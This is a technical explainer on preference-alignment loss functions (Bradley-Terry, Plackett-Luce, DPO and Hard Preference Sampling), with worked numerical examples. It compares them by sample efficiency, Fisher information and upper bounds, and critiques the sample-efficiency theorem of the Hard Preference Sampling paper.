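# Judging preference-alignment losses by sample efficiency and reward margin

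## Preference data, ranking models and the losses built on them

Preference alignment is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which answers to a request are better. Before this stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text (pre-training), and then to imitate good answers to sample requests (supervised fine-tuning). Imitation has limits because there is rarely one correct way to be polite or harmless, for example. People also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

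The model is trained on the comparisons using a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how badly the model fits the data. Training lowers that number step by step. Researchers have proposed many losses for preference data, and a large share of them are based on two much older statistical models, the Bradley-Terry model (1952) and the Plackett-Luce model (Luce 1959, Plackett 1975).

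### What a preference dataset holds

A preference dataset contains m prompts, n responses to each prompt, and a ranking of the responses from best to worst. When n is 2, the ranking is a single comparison between a preferred and a dispreferred response. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several language models. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

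According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so any model of such data has to allow for chance.

Software can also rank the responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese and English models. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model and had another language model score each one for helpfulness or for safety. They kept the best and worst responses as a pair if the scores were far enough apart, which gave them about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of their two models. In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated 100 responses per prompt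 and scored them with an external reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preference.

### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

Both models attach a number r(x, y), the reward, to each response y to a prompt x. Nobody observes the reward directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that response 1 beats response 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

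P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. It equals one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a judge perceives each reward with random error and picks whichever response looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the judge's choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

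The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), then the best of those left, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is the product, over each position k, of

exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(rₙ))

If three responses have reward weights exp(r) of 4, 2 and 1 (rewards of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0), the Plackett-Luce model ranks response 1 first with probability 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7. Response 2 then ranks ahead of response 3 with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, and response 3 takes the last place with probability 1. The order 1, 2, 3 has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. The reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21, or about 5%. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

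The product form makes strong assumptions. If response 1 has odds of 2 to 1 over response 2, it must keep those odds whether or not response 3 is on the list, and one set of rewards must fit every judge. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that Plackett-Luce matches the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard model in survival statistics, and inherits its restrictions. Nagpal expects Plackett-Luce to misestimate preferences on polarising subjects, where annotators are divided.

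### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to infer rewards from rankings, picks the rewards that make the observed rankings most probable. Suppose 300 people compare responses A and B, and 200 prefer A. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the probability of this outcome is proportional to σ(d)²⁰⁰ × (1 − σ(d))¹⁰⁰. This peaks at σ(d) = 2/3, so the estimate is d = ln 2, or about 0.69. The data determine only the difference between the rewards, because adding the same constant to both leaves every probability unchanged.

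In practice, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product over prompts into a sum. For a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and for full rankings it is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability. Most pairs in a language dataset occur once, not 300 times, so developers cannot estimate each reward separately. They fit one function to all prompts together. If that function is linear in features from the language model, as Liu and colleagues explain, the task becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between features.

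When a preference pair occurs only once, no finite reward gap minimises its loss, which keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. Only conflicting judgements on similar prompts, constraints on the reward function, or the decision to stop training can limit the gap.

### How Direct Preference Optimization removes the reward model

The InstructGPT developers first fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both jobs with one loss, known as DPO. Their derivation starts from the usual goal of the reinforcement learning step. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training, also called the policy, gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen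 copy from before preference training. The policy should maximise the average, over the responses it generates, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

This problem has an exact solution:

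π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, divide the objective by −β and absorb the reward into the logarithm. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution just given, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

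Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can feasibly compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. With s(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the pairwise DPO loss is

−log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

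The quantity s(y) is the implicit reward: the reward that the trained model assigns to a response through its own probabilities. Z(x) cancels from every factor of the Plackett-Luce product as well, so the loss for a full ranking from y₁ (best) to yₙ (worst) is the sum, over each position k, of

−log( exp(s(yₖ)) / (exp(s(yₖ)) + … + exp(s(yₙ))) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2. Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(s(y⁻) − s(y⁺)), which is close to 1 when the dispreferred response scores much higher and close to 0 when the preferred response does. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

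### What beta does

The three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1 show how β affects the ideal policy. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the solution above with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With β = 0.5, the weights are squared to 16, 4 and 1, and response 1 receives 76% of the probability. With β = 0.1, the weights are raised to the tenth power, and response 1 receives 99.9%. With a very large β, the ideal policy is almost the same as the reference model. With no penalty, the best policy always outputs a response with the highest reward (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*).

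The same paper stresses that the penalty also carries the reference model's biases into the trained policy, even when the reward is correct. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives them about 19%, 76% and 5%. Response 2 is still four times as likely as response 1, although its reward is lower. A high reward therefore means that a response has become more likely relative to its competitors than it was under the reference model, not that it is likely overall.

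In the DPO loss, β also converts between probabilities and reward. The loss implies a 2/3 chance that the preferred response wins when its implicit reward is ln 2 higher than the dispreferred response's. To reach that margin, the trained model's odds of producing the preferred response over the dispreferred one must be 2^(1/β) times the reference model's. That factor is 4 at the β of 0.5 in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* and 1,024 at the β of 0.1 that Zou and colleagues chose.

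### Three uses of one ranking

A loss can use a ranking of n responses in several ways, and the choice affects how much a model can learn from the ranking. The Plackett-Luce likelihood scores the full ranking. A pairwise loss splits the ranking into all n(n − 1)/2 pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. A top-choice loss keeps only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product, the probability that the top response is chosen over all the others. The following calculations use the order 1, 2, 3 and weights 4, 2 and 1.

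| Use of the ranking | Factors | Product | Loss (negative logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 0.97 |
| All pairs | 2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 | 16/45 | 1.03 |
| Top choice only | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0.56 |

The sizes of these losses say nothing about which method is better, because each one refers to a different event.

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the comparisons as independent. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots, notes that the split keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. A ranking cannot contain a cycle (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, or the reverse), but in the example, independent comparisons would produce one with probability 8/45. Ranking four responses to a prompt gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The InstructGPT developers found that shuffling these dependent pairs into one large dataset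 made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that estimates from both the full likelihood and the all-pairs loss, which splits each ranking into pairs, converge to the true reward parameters as the number of prompts grows. The proof assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is linear in known features. The two losses differ in how much data they need.

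Top-choice losses ignore the order among the dispreferred responses. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) uses one for recommender systems, where each example has one preferred item and several unordered dispreferred ones. *STAIF* (2026) uses one for following complex instructions. Both put the DPO reward into the top-choice probability, and the loss reduces to ordinary pairwise DPO when there is only one dispreferred response.

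Zou and colleagues base their method, Hard Preference Sampling, on a top-choice loss even though their data include a full order. They object that the later Plackett-Luce factors teach the model to treat a harmful response as "preferred" to a worse one. This objection seems weaker than it sounds. In the example, the factor 2/3 depends only on the gap between responses 2 and 3, so training can raise it by lowering response 3's score, without bringing response 2 any closer to response 1.

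Many developers keep even less than the top choice. The LLM-jp-4 pairs of best and worst response leave out the two in the middle.

### The two claims for a new loss

A common argument for a new loss is that it is more sample-efficient, meaning that it needs less data to reach a given accuracy on a given target. Zou and colleagues claim that Hard Preference Sampling needs less data than the Plackett-Luce likelihood. This seems surprising because Hard Preference Sampling is a top-choice loss, which ignores part of every ranking that the full likelihood uses.

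The other argument concerns the reward margin, the reward of the preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. Zou and colleagues claim that their loss maximises this margin and that a high margin "means less dispreferred or unethical generation". The reasoning is based on the implicit reward, for which a wider margin means that the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one have risen since the start of training. If the reward of the preferred response stays fixed, the dispreferred response must have become less likely. If the dispreferred responses are the harmful ones, the model should now produce less harm.

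A dataset or training run may fail to meet any of the conditions in that chain. The paper introduces its analysis by stating the first, a fixed reward for the preferred response. Whether the second holds depends on what the rankings measured. Of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, only 1,193 came from the source that the judge scored for safety. In nearly all the others, the dispreferred response was the one with the lowest helpfulness score.

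## What it means to need less data than Plackett-Luce likelihood

A claim that one loss needs less data than another is incomplete unless it specifies a unit, a target and a measure. The unit might be a prompt, a ranked response, a human judgement or an hour of computing time. The target might be the rewards, the best response to each prompt, or the quality of the trained model's answers. The measure might be a proven upper limit on the error, the variance of the estimates in very large datasets, or a plot of measured error against dataset size. For example, a checkable claim would be that, in simulation, loss A needs 2,000 prompts with four ranked responses each to estimate the rewards to within 0.1, while loss B needs 3,000. With a different unit or target, loss B might need less data.

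Classical statistics also gives a reason to expect that Plackett-Luce likelihood is difficult to improve on. If people rank responses the way the Plackett-Luce model describes, then with enough data almost no method can estimate the rewards more accurately than maximizing this likelihood.

### Consistency and Fisher information

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. It is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Minimising the Plackett-Luce loss gives a consistent estimator when the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, but some sensible-looking ways of using rankings give inconsistent ones.

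Suppose a developer keeps only the best and worst response from each ranking, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did with rankings of four. With the same three responses, weighted 4, 2 and 1, the developer keeps responses 1 and 3 when the order is 1, 2, 3 (probability 8/21) or 3, 2, 1 (probability 1/21). Response 1 therefore wins this pair eight times as often as it loses, although its true odds over response 3 are 4 to 1. A Bradley-Terry fit to these pairs estimates the reward margin as ln 8, or 2.08, when the true value is ln 4, or 1.39. Collecting more rankings does not correct this error. The fit still puts the three responses in the right order, so the method may be good enough if the developer only needs the order.

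*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes which ways of splitting a ranking into pairs are consistent. If a response wins any pair, the dataset must also pair it with every other response ranked below it, and all of those pairs must have equal weight. Splitting a ranking into all its pairs meets this condition, but keeping only the best and worst responses does not.

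Consistent estimators can differ in how fast their errors shrink with more data. Fisher information measures how much an observation can reveal about an unknown quantity. For one comparison between two responses whose rewards differ by d, the information about d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). This is 1/4 when the rewards are equal and 2/9 when the odds are 2 to 1. When d is 4, it is only 0.018 because the outcome is almost certain.

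Information from independent observations adds up. In the earlier example, 200 of 300 people preferred response A to response B, so the total information at the estimated odds of 2 to 1 is 300 × 2/9, or about 67.

Under the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimator (one whose errors average out to zero) is at least 1 divided by the total information. Here the limit is 1/67, or 0.015, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.12. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people. With several unknown rewards, the information becomes a matrix, and the bound applies to every difference between rewards.

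Under standard conditions, the maximum likelihood estimator is asymptotically efficient, meaning that its variance approaches the Cramér-Rao lower bound as the data grow. A top-choice loss is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it ignores the order of the remaining responses, and discarding data can never add information.

The guarantee is about large samples, and a biased or even inconsistent method can be more accurate on small ones. Khetan and Oh simulated partial rankings of 128 items from a catalogue of 1,024 and compared a consistent method with an inconsistent one that used the same number of pairs, chosen at random and weighted equally. The consistent method's error kept falling as the number of rankings grew. When there were few rankings, the inconsistent method could have the smaller error because its estimates varied less.

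It is unclear how large a sample has to be for the classical theory to apply to a language model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that only the last layer of the reward model is trained. Even that layer has many parameters, since Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A dataset of 33,000 prompts, the size of InstructGPT's, has only about eight prompts for each of 4,096 features, and DPO can adjust billions of weights. The classical theory is still a good guide to which losses use the data well, but it does not predict the exact error of a trained model.

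### How much information a ranking holds

Under the Plackett-Luce model, we can calculate how much information a top-choice loss discards. The calculation here is original, although several published bounds contain the same sums.

Suppose all n responses to a prompt have the same reward. The ranking is a series of choices, from all n responses down to the last two. For one choice from k responses, write 1 next to the chosen response and 0 next to the others. Each entry equals 1 with probability 1/k, so its variance is (1/k)(1 − 1/k). Fisher information about the rewards, added up over the responses, is the sum of these k variances:

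k × (1/k)(1 − 1/k) = 1 − 1/k

A choice from four responses therefore holds 3/4 of a unit of information, and a choice from two holds 1/2. The top choice alone holds 1 − 1/n. The full ranking holds the sum over all its stages:

(1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/(n − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = n − Hₙ

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the advantage of the full ranking:

n(n − Hₙ) / (n − 1)

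With four responses, the stages add up to 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or 1.92, which is 2.56 times the 0.75 for the top choice. Because equal rewards make the responses interchangeable, the same ratio applies to the difference between any two rewards. It also applies to a reward function that is linear in known features.

Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, likewise obtain the precision of the full-ranking estimator by adding up terms position by position. They give a separate formula for splitting rankings into pairs, because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. With this formula, the comparison can include that method too.

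Equal weights also distort the balance between stages. In a ranking of ten, the top response wins nine pairs and the ninth wins one. The first choice therefore gets nine times the weight of the last, although it holds less than twice as much information (0.9 against 0.5). Khetan and Oh correct this by dividing each pair's weight by the number of responses ranked below its winner, so that every stage has the same total weight.

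The table shows how much information each way of using a ranking provides when all rewards are equal, as a multiple of the information in the top choice.

| Responses ranked (n) | One random pair | Top choice | All pairs, equal weights | All pairs, weighted by stage | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
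| 100 | 0.51 | 1 | 74 | 95 | 96 |

For estimating rewards, picking the best of 100 responses gives only about twice as much information as a single comparison between two of them. Nearly all the information in a long ranking comes from the choices after the first, but a partial ranking can still provide a good part of it. Stopping the same sum after three stages shows that naming the top three of ten responses in order gives 2.96 times as much information as naming only the best.

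Splitting a ranking into pairs loses much less information than keeping only the top choice. With equal weights and equal rewards, the loss is 6% for n = 4 and approaches a quarter for very long rankings. This fits simulations by Han and Xu, in which the split-pair estimator's standard deviation was only slightly larger than the full-ranking estimator's. With weights that depend on the stage, the loss is 3% or less for the lengths in the table. Khetan and Oh simulated lists of top items from sets of 128 and found that the weighted method performed identically to maximum likelihood, while equal weights did worse.

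These ratios change when the rewards differ. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the full ranking contains 1.72 times as much total information as the top choice, close to the 1.75 for three equal rewards. With weights of 100, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 14 because the top choice is nearly always response 1 and so provides little information, while the second choice still shows how the other two compare.

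### Prompts, responses, judgements and computing time

Longer rankings hold more information but take more resources to produce, so whether they are more efficient depends on which resource the developer wants to save. The next table compares a full ranking with separate pairwise comparisons, again with equal rewards and randomly chosen responses. Each entry is the information a ranking gives per unit, divided by what separate comparisons give.

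| Responses ranked (n) | Per prompt | Per ranked response | Per pair in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 190 | 3.8 | 0.04 |

A developer with 1,000 rankings of four responses can report the dataset's size as 1,000 prompts, 4,000 responses or 6,000 pairs. For estimating rewards, the dataset is about as informative as 3,800 separate comparisons. Rankings therefore look very efficient to someone who counts prompts and inefficient to someone who counts pairs.

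Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, measure the amount of data by the number of ranked items. Many users each rank a few items from a fixed catalogue, such as films, and the rankings are used to estimate one reward for each item. They proved that if each user gets a random set of items, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/(mn), where m is the number of rankings and n is the length of each. Doubling the length of every ranking therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of rankings. No method can improve on this error by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

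The same rate holds if the analyst splits every ranking into all its pairs. It even holds for a more wasteful method that splits each ranking into n/2 pairs with no item in common and ignores every other comparison. Hajek and colleagues call both methods nearly optimal, but their term allows large constant factors, and a developer who pays for every label would not call a method nearly optimal if it needed four times as much data. In their simulation with 1,024 items, they cut long rankings into shorter ones while keeping the total number of ranked items the same. Going from full rankings to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all the rewards were equal, and about sixfold when the rewards ranged from −2 to 2. The fourfold increase agrees with the table above, where the advantage per ranked response approaches 4.

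Human effort is harder to count because a ranking of four responses could be one task, three successive choices or six comparisons, and the time it takes depends on how the person does it. People also become unreliable when the list is long. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options. Ranking 100 responses is realistic only if software does it, and then most of the work is generating and scoring the responses.

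Comparing the losses by computing time can give yet another answer. The full-ranking loss takes little computation once each response has a score, and the all-pairs and top-choice losses in their plain form need the same n scores. Producing those scores takes most of the computation for a large language model, so the three losses should take about the same time per prompt.

Han and Xu calculate that finding the theoretical standard errors for rankings of eight items takes 720 times as much computation with the full likelihood as with split pairs. Because of this, they did not use the full likelihood on their horse-racing data, which has up to 14 horses in a race. This is a good reason to use split pairs when standard errors are needed, but it doesn't affect how many rankings either method needs.

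### Rewards, best responses and good policies

The information table applies to a developer who wants to estimate the rewards. Someone who only needs the best response may have little use for the extra information in a full ranking. In the example with weights of 100, 1 and 1, nearly all of that extra information is about the order of the two losing responses.

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies a learner that repeatedly picks k items from a fixed set and sees which one wins, with the goal of finding an item that is close to the best with high probability. Up to constant factors, the learner needs as many rounds with large groups as with pairs. It needs fewer rounds if it also sees the order of the top few items. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports that larger groups also bring no such improvement under winner-only feedback when the goal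 is a nearly correct ranking of all the items.

When one item is chosen from 100, the learner finds out that it beat 99 rivals but not how those rivals compare with each other. In the calculation above, at equal rewards, a choice from k items holds 1 − 1/k units of information and a choice from two holds 1/2, so the larger set can never provide more than twice as much. A gain of that size doesn't show up in results that give only orders of magnitude.

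A language model developer usually wants a good policy, and accurate reward estimates do not guarantee one. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward converges. Even so, the policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

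This can happen because their measure of reward error gives little weight to responses that rarely appear in the data. The estimate for such a response can be far too high without raising the measured error much, and the policy then picks that response. Zhu and colleagues also tested a pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated value of responses that the data barely cover. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. They confirmed the difference in simulations with 10 to 500 samples, running each sample size 100 times. They think this result also helps explain why InstructGPT needed a penalty for moving away from its original policy.

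A new training method could produce a better policy than plain maximum likelihood from the same data without estimating rewards any better. That would be useful, but the developer should not describe it as more efficient reward estimation. The gain might come from the method's added caution, which someone using the Plackett-Luce likelihood could also add.

### Upper bounds can put the methods in the wrong order

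Many papers support a claim of sample efficiency with an upper bound, a proof that the error will stay below some value with high probability. Zhu and colleagues proved such bounds for both the full-ranking estimator and the split-pair estimator. Let p be the number of reward parameters and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. Leaving out a term for regularisation, the bound on the full-ranking estimator has the form

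C × √( n⁴ (p + log(1/δ)) / (γ² m) )

and the bound on the split-pair estimator has the form

C × √( (p + log(1/δ)) / (γ² m) )

Here C is a constant, and γ depends on how large the rewards can be and differs somewhat between the two bounds. Both bounds fall as 1/√m, but the full-ranking bound also grows with n² and the split-pair bound does not. If these bounds described the real errors, the full-ranking estimator would need n⁴ times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy, even before accounting for the difference in γ. That is 256 times as many for n = 4 and 6,561 times for n = 9.

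The same paper also proves that the full-ranking estimator has the smaller asymptotic variance, although its bounds favour split pairs. At equal rewards, the formulas behind the information table imply that split pairs need about 6% more prompts than full rankings for n = 4 and about 14% more for n = 9. Zhu and colleagues describe the dependence of their full-ranking bound on n as "likely to be loose" and suggest that the apparent advantage of split pairs comes from the analysis rather than the method.

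Their simulation supports this. They drew the features and the true parameters from a three-dimensional normal distribution, generated rankings of four and of nine responses, and varied the number of samples from 10 to 500. Both estimators converged as the number of samples increased. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine responses than with four.

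An upper bound limits how large an error can be, but the real error may be far below it, so comparing two upper bounds cannot show which method is better. Proving that method A needs less data than method B requires an upper bound on A's error that is below a lower bound on B's error, for the same target and under the same assumptions. Zou and colleagues also support their claim for Hard Preference Sampling with a bound, so their claim must meet this requirement too.

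Later work shows how much a bound can depend on the method of proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list three earlier results for ranked feedback, including the one by Zhu and colleagues. In all three, the bound gets worse as the rankings get longer, growing with n² or n³. Lee and colleagues found this counterintuitive, since a longer ranking contains more comparisons. Their method chooses which responses to show the judge, preferring sets about which the method is most uncertain. If every set has n responses, their bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to p/√(nm), apart from logarithmic factors, so it improves with n. They also proved a lower bound proportional to p/(n√m).

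The earlier bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with B, a limit on the size of the reward parameters, and is about 148 when B = 5. Lee and colleagues removed this factor from the leading term of their bound and argue that it came from loose analysis, not from the problem itself. A new loss may therefore have a smaller exponent or constant in its bound only because its proof was more careful. Crediting the loss would be premature until someone has analyzed the Plackett-Luce likelihood just as carefully.

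### Learning curves

Experiments can measure the data saving directly with learning curves, which plot each method's error against the amount of data, m. The saving is the horizontal distance between two curves at the same error. Many comparisons train each method at only one dataset size, which gives only the vertical distance, the difference in error at that size. If both errors fall as 1/√m, a method with a 10% lower error needs about 19% less data to match the other's error. But one curve may level off while the other keeps falling, as in the simulation by Khetan and Oh, and a comparison at a single dataset size cannot show this.

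A learning curve also depends on how the developer fits the model. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the split-pair loss performed better than the full Plackett-Luce loss, although the full loss has lower asymptotic variance. Their method updates its estimate after each ranking with a quick approximate step and does not maximise either likelihood exactly. It also uses the loss to choose which responses to show next, and they measured the quality of the policy, not the accuracy of the rewards. Their result is good evidence for split pairs in that procedure, but it does not contradict the theory of maximum likelihood, which assumes exact maximisation.

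## Checking one claim: Hard Preference Sampling against Plackett-Luce

Zou and colleagues presented Hard Preference Sampling (HPS) at ICML in 2025. They support their claim of better sample efficiency with a theorem and a comparison of training times. The theorem compares two upper bounds, and its proof treats the HPS loss as a likelihood, which it is not. The training times show a real saving in computation rather than in samples.

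### How the method works

Hard Preference Sampling is motivated by the objection that the full Plackett-Luce likelihood also trains the model to rank one harmful answer above a worse one. The objection has some basis at the start of training. Suppose a prompt has five ranked responses and every implicit reward is still zero. The gradient of the Plackett-Luce loss then pushes the scores of the top three responses up by 0.80, 0.55 and 0.22, in units of the step size, and the last two down by 0.28 and 1.28. If only the top response is harmless, the first step pushes two harmful responses towards higher probability. A top-choice loss pushes the top response up by the same 0.80 and each of the others down by 0.20.

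HPS therefore starts from the top-choice loss, whose denominator adds up exp(s(y)) over all n responses, with s for the implicit reward. The terms for the dispreferred responses add up to n − 1 times their average. Zou and colleagues replace this plain average with a weighted one:

−log( exp(s(y₁)) / (exp(s(y₁)) + (n − 1) × [q₂ exp(s(y₂)) + … + qₙ exp(s(yₙ))]) )

The weights q add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(γ × r_est), where r_est is the response's estimated reward. The estimate comes from the dataset or an external reward model and stays fixed during training. The constant γ (unrelated to the γ in Zhu and colleagues' bounds) controls how strongly the loss concentrates on hard dispreferred responses, which have nearly as high a reward as the preferred response. Zou and colleagues set γ above 1.

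In the example with reward weights 4, 2 and 1, suppose response 1 comes first and the estimated rewards are exact. With γ = 0, responses 2 and 3 get equal weight, and the HPS loss is the ordinary top-choice loss. Their weights are 2/3 and 1/3 with γ = 1, and 4/5 and 1/5 with γ = 2. With γ = 5, response 2 gets 97% of the weight. Doubling all the external reward model's scores has the same effect as doubling γ, so the effect of γ also depends on the scale of those scores.

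The argument for this weighting comes from supervised and contrastive learning, where researchers have found that near misses are especially useful training examples. A model that can tell the preferred response from its closest alternative should also reject alternatives that are easier to distinguish.

Computing the loss over all n responses is expensive, so in practice Zou and colleagues draw a single dispreferred response for each prompt, with the probabilities q. If response j is drawn and the factor n − 1 stays in the formula, the loss becomes

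−log σ( s(y₁) − s(yⱼ) − ln(n − 1) )

This is the pairwise DPO loss with a constant subtracted from the reward margin. For 100 responses, the constant is ln 99, or about 4.6.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

The theorem concerns the distance between the estimated reward parameters and the true ones. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the squared distance is the squared error in the reward difference between two responses, averaged over all prompts and all pairs of responses to each prompt. The distance therefore includes errors in the reward differences between dispreferred responses.

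Zou and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −α₀ and α₀, that the reward function changes smoothly with its parameters, and that the true parameters lie within a known distance of zero. With p parameters and an accepted failure probability δ, and leaving out a smaller term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the bound for HPS is

C₁ × √( (p + log(1/δ)) / (ζ² m) ), where 1/ζ = 2 + (n − 1) exp(2α₀) + exp(−2α₀)

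and the bound for the Plackett-Luce likelihood is

C₂ × √( n⁴ exp(8α₀) (p + log(1/δ)) / m )

The first bound is of order n/√m, since 1/ζ grows in proportion to n, and the second is of order n²/√m. The theorem's conclusion is that HPS estimates the true parameters more accurately from the same amount of data.

### How the proof works

Both halves of the proof use the same argument. The estimated parameters minimise the loss, so their loss is no higher than that of the true parameters. If the loss curves upwards strongly enough around the true parameters, its minimum can be far from them only if the loss has a steep slope there. The error is then at most that slope divided by the curvature.

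For HPS, the proof writes the loss as −log σ(g), where g is the reward of the preferred response minus ln(n − 1) and minus the weighted average reward of the dispreferred responses. The loss's curvature in g is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is smallest when g is as negative as the assumptions allow. This gives the lower limit ζ.

The next step bounds the slope at the true parameters. The proof treats each prompt as an independent coin toss that the preferred response wins with probability σ(g). Each prompt then adds a random term to the slope, with mean zero and size at most 1. These terms largely cancel, so the average slope over m prompts is of order √(p/m). Dividing by ζ gives the HPS bound.

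The Plackett-Luce half follows the proof by Zhu and colleagues. Its n⁴ is the product of two worst-case bounds of n², one for the size of the random terms and one for how the comparisons within a ranking can align. The actual terms may be far below both bounds.

Several steps in the HPS half do not hold in general. The definition of g contains the weighted average of the rewards, but the actual loss contains the logarithm of the weighted average of their exponentials. The second is larger unless only one dispreferred response is drawn or the rewards are all the same.

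Another step requires the curvature to be at least ζ times the squared error measure, which is not always true. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, which is 0 for the preferred response and 1 and −1 for two equally weighted dispreferred responses. The dispreferred features average to 0, so changing the parameter does not change g, and the curvature is zero. But the error measure is positive, because a wrong parameter gives wrong reward differences. Varied prompts might make such cases rare, but the proof applies the inequality to any dataset.

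The proof also has to cover reward functions that are not linear in their parameters. It averages a constant over m prompts, which should leave the constant unchanged, but the next line divides it by m, so the term wrongly vanishes as the data grow. The term is zero for linear rewards, so the mistake matters only for nonlinear ones, such as the implicit reward of a language model.

The official ICML record of the paper by Zou and colleagues lists no correction.

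### Two bounds do not rank two methods

Even if its proof were correct, the theorem would not show that the actual error of HPS is no larger than that of Plackett-Luce. In the appendix, that conclusion rests on HPS having the smaller upper bound, but a method with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger actual error.

These bounds are a poor guide to real performance. With five responses per prompt, α₀ = 1, and equal constants C₁ and C₂, the Plackett-Luce bound is about 43 times the HPS bound. If the bounds were the actual errors, Plackett-Luce would need about 1,900 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy. But by the information calculation in the previous section, a full ranking of five equally good responses holds 3.4 times as much information about the rewards as the top choice alone. The unweighted top-choice loss therefore needs about 3.4 times as many prompts as Plackett-Luce.

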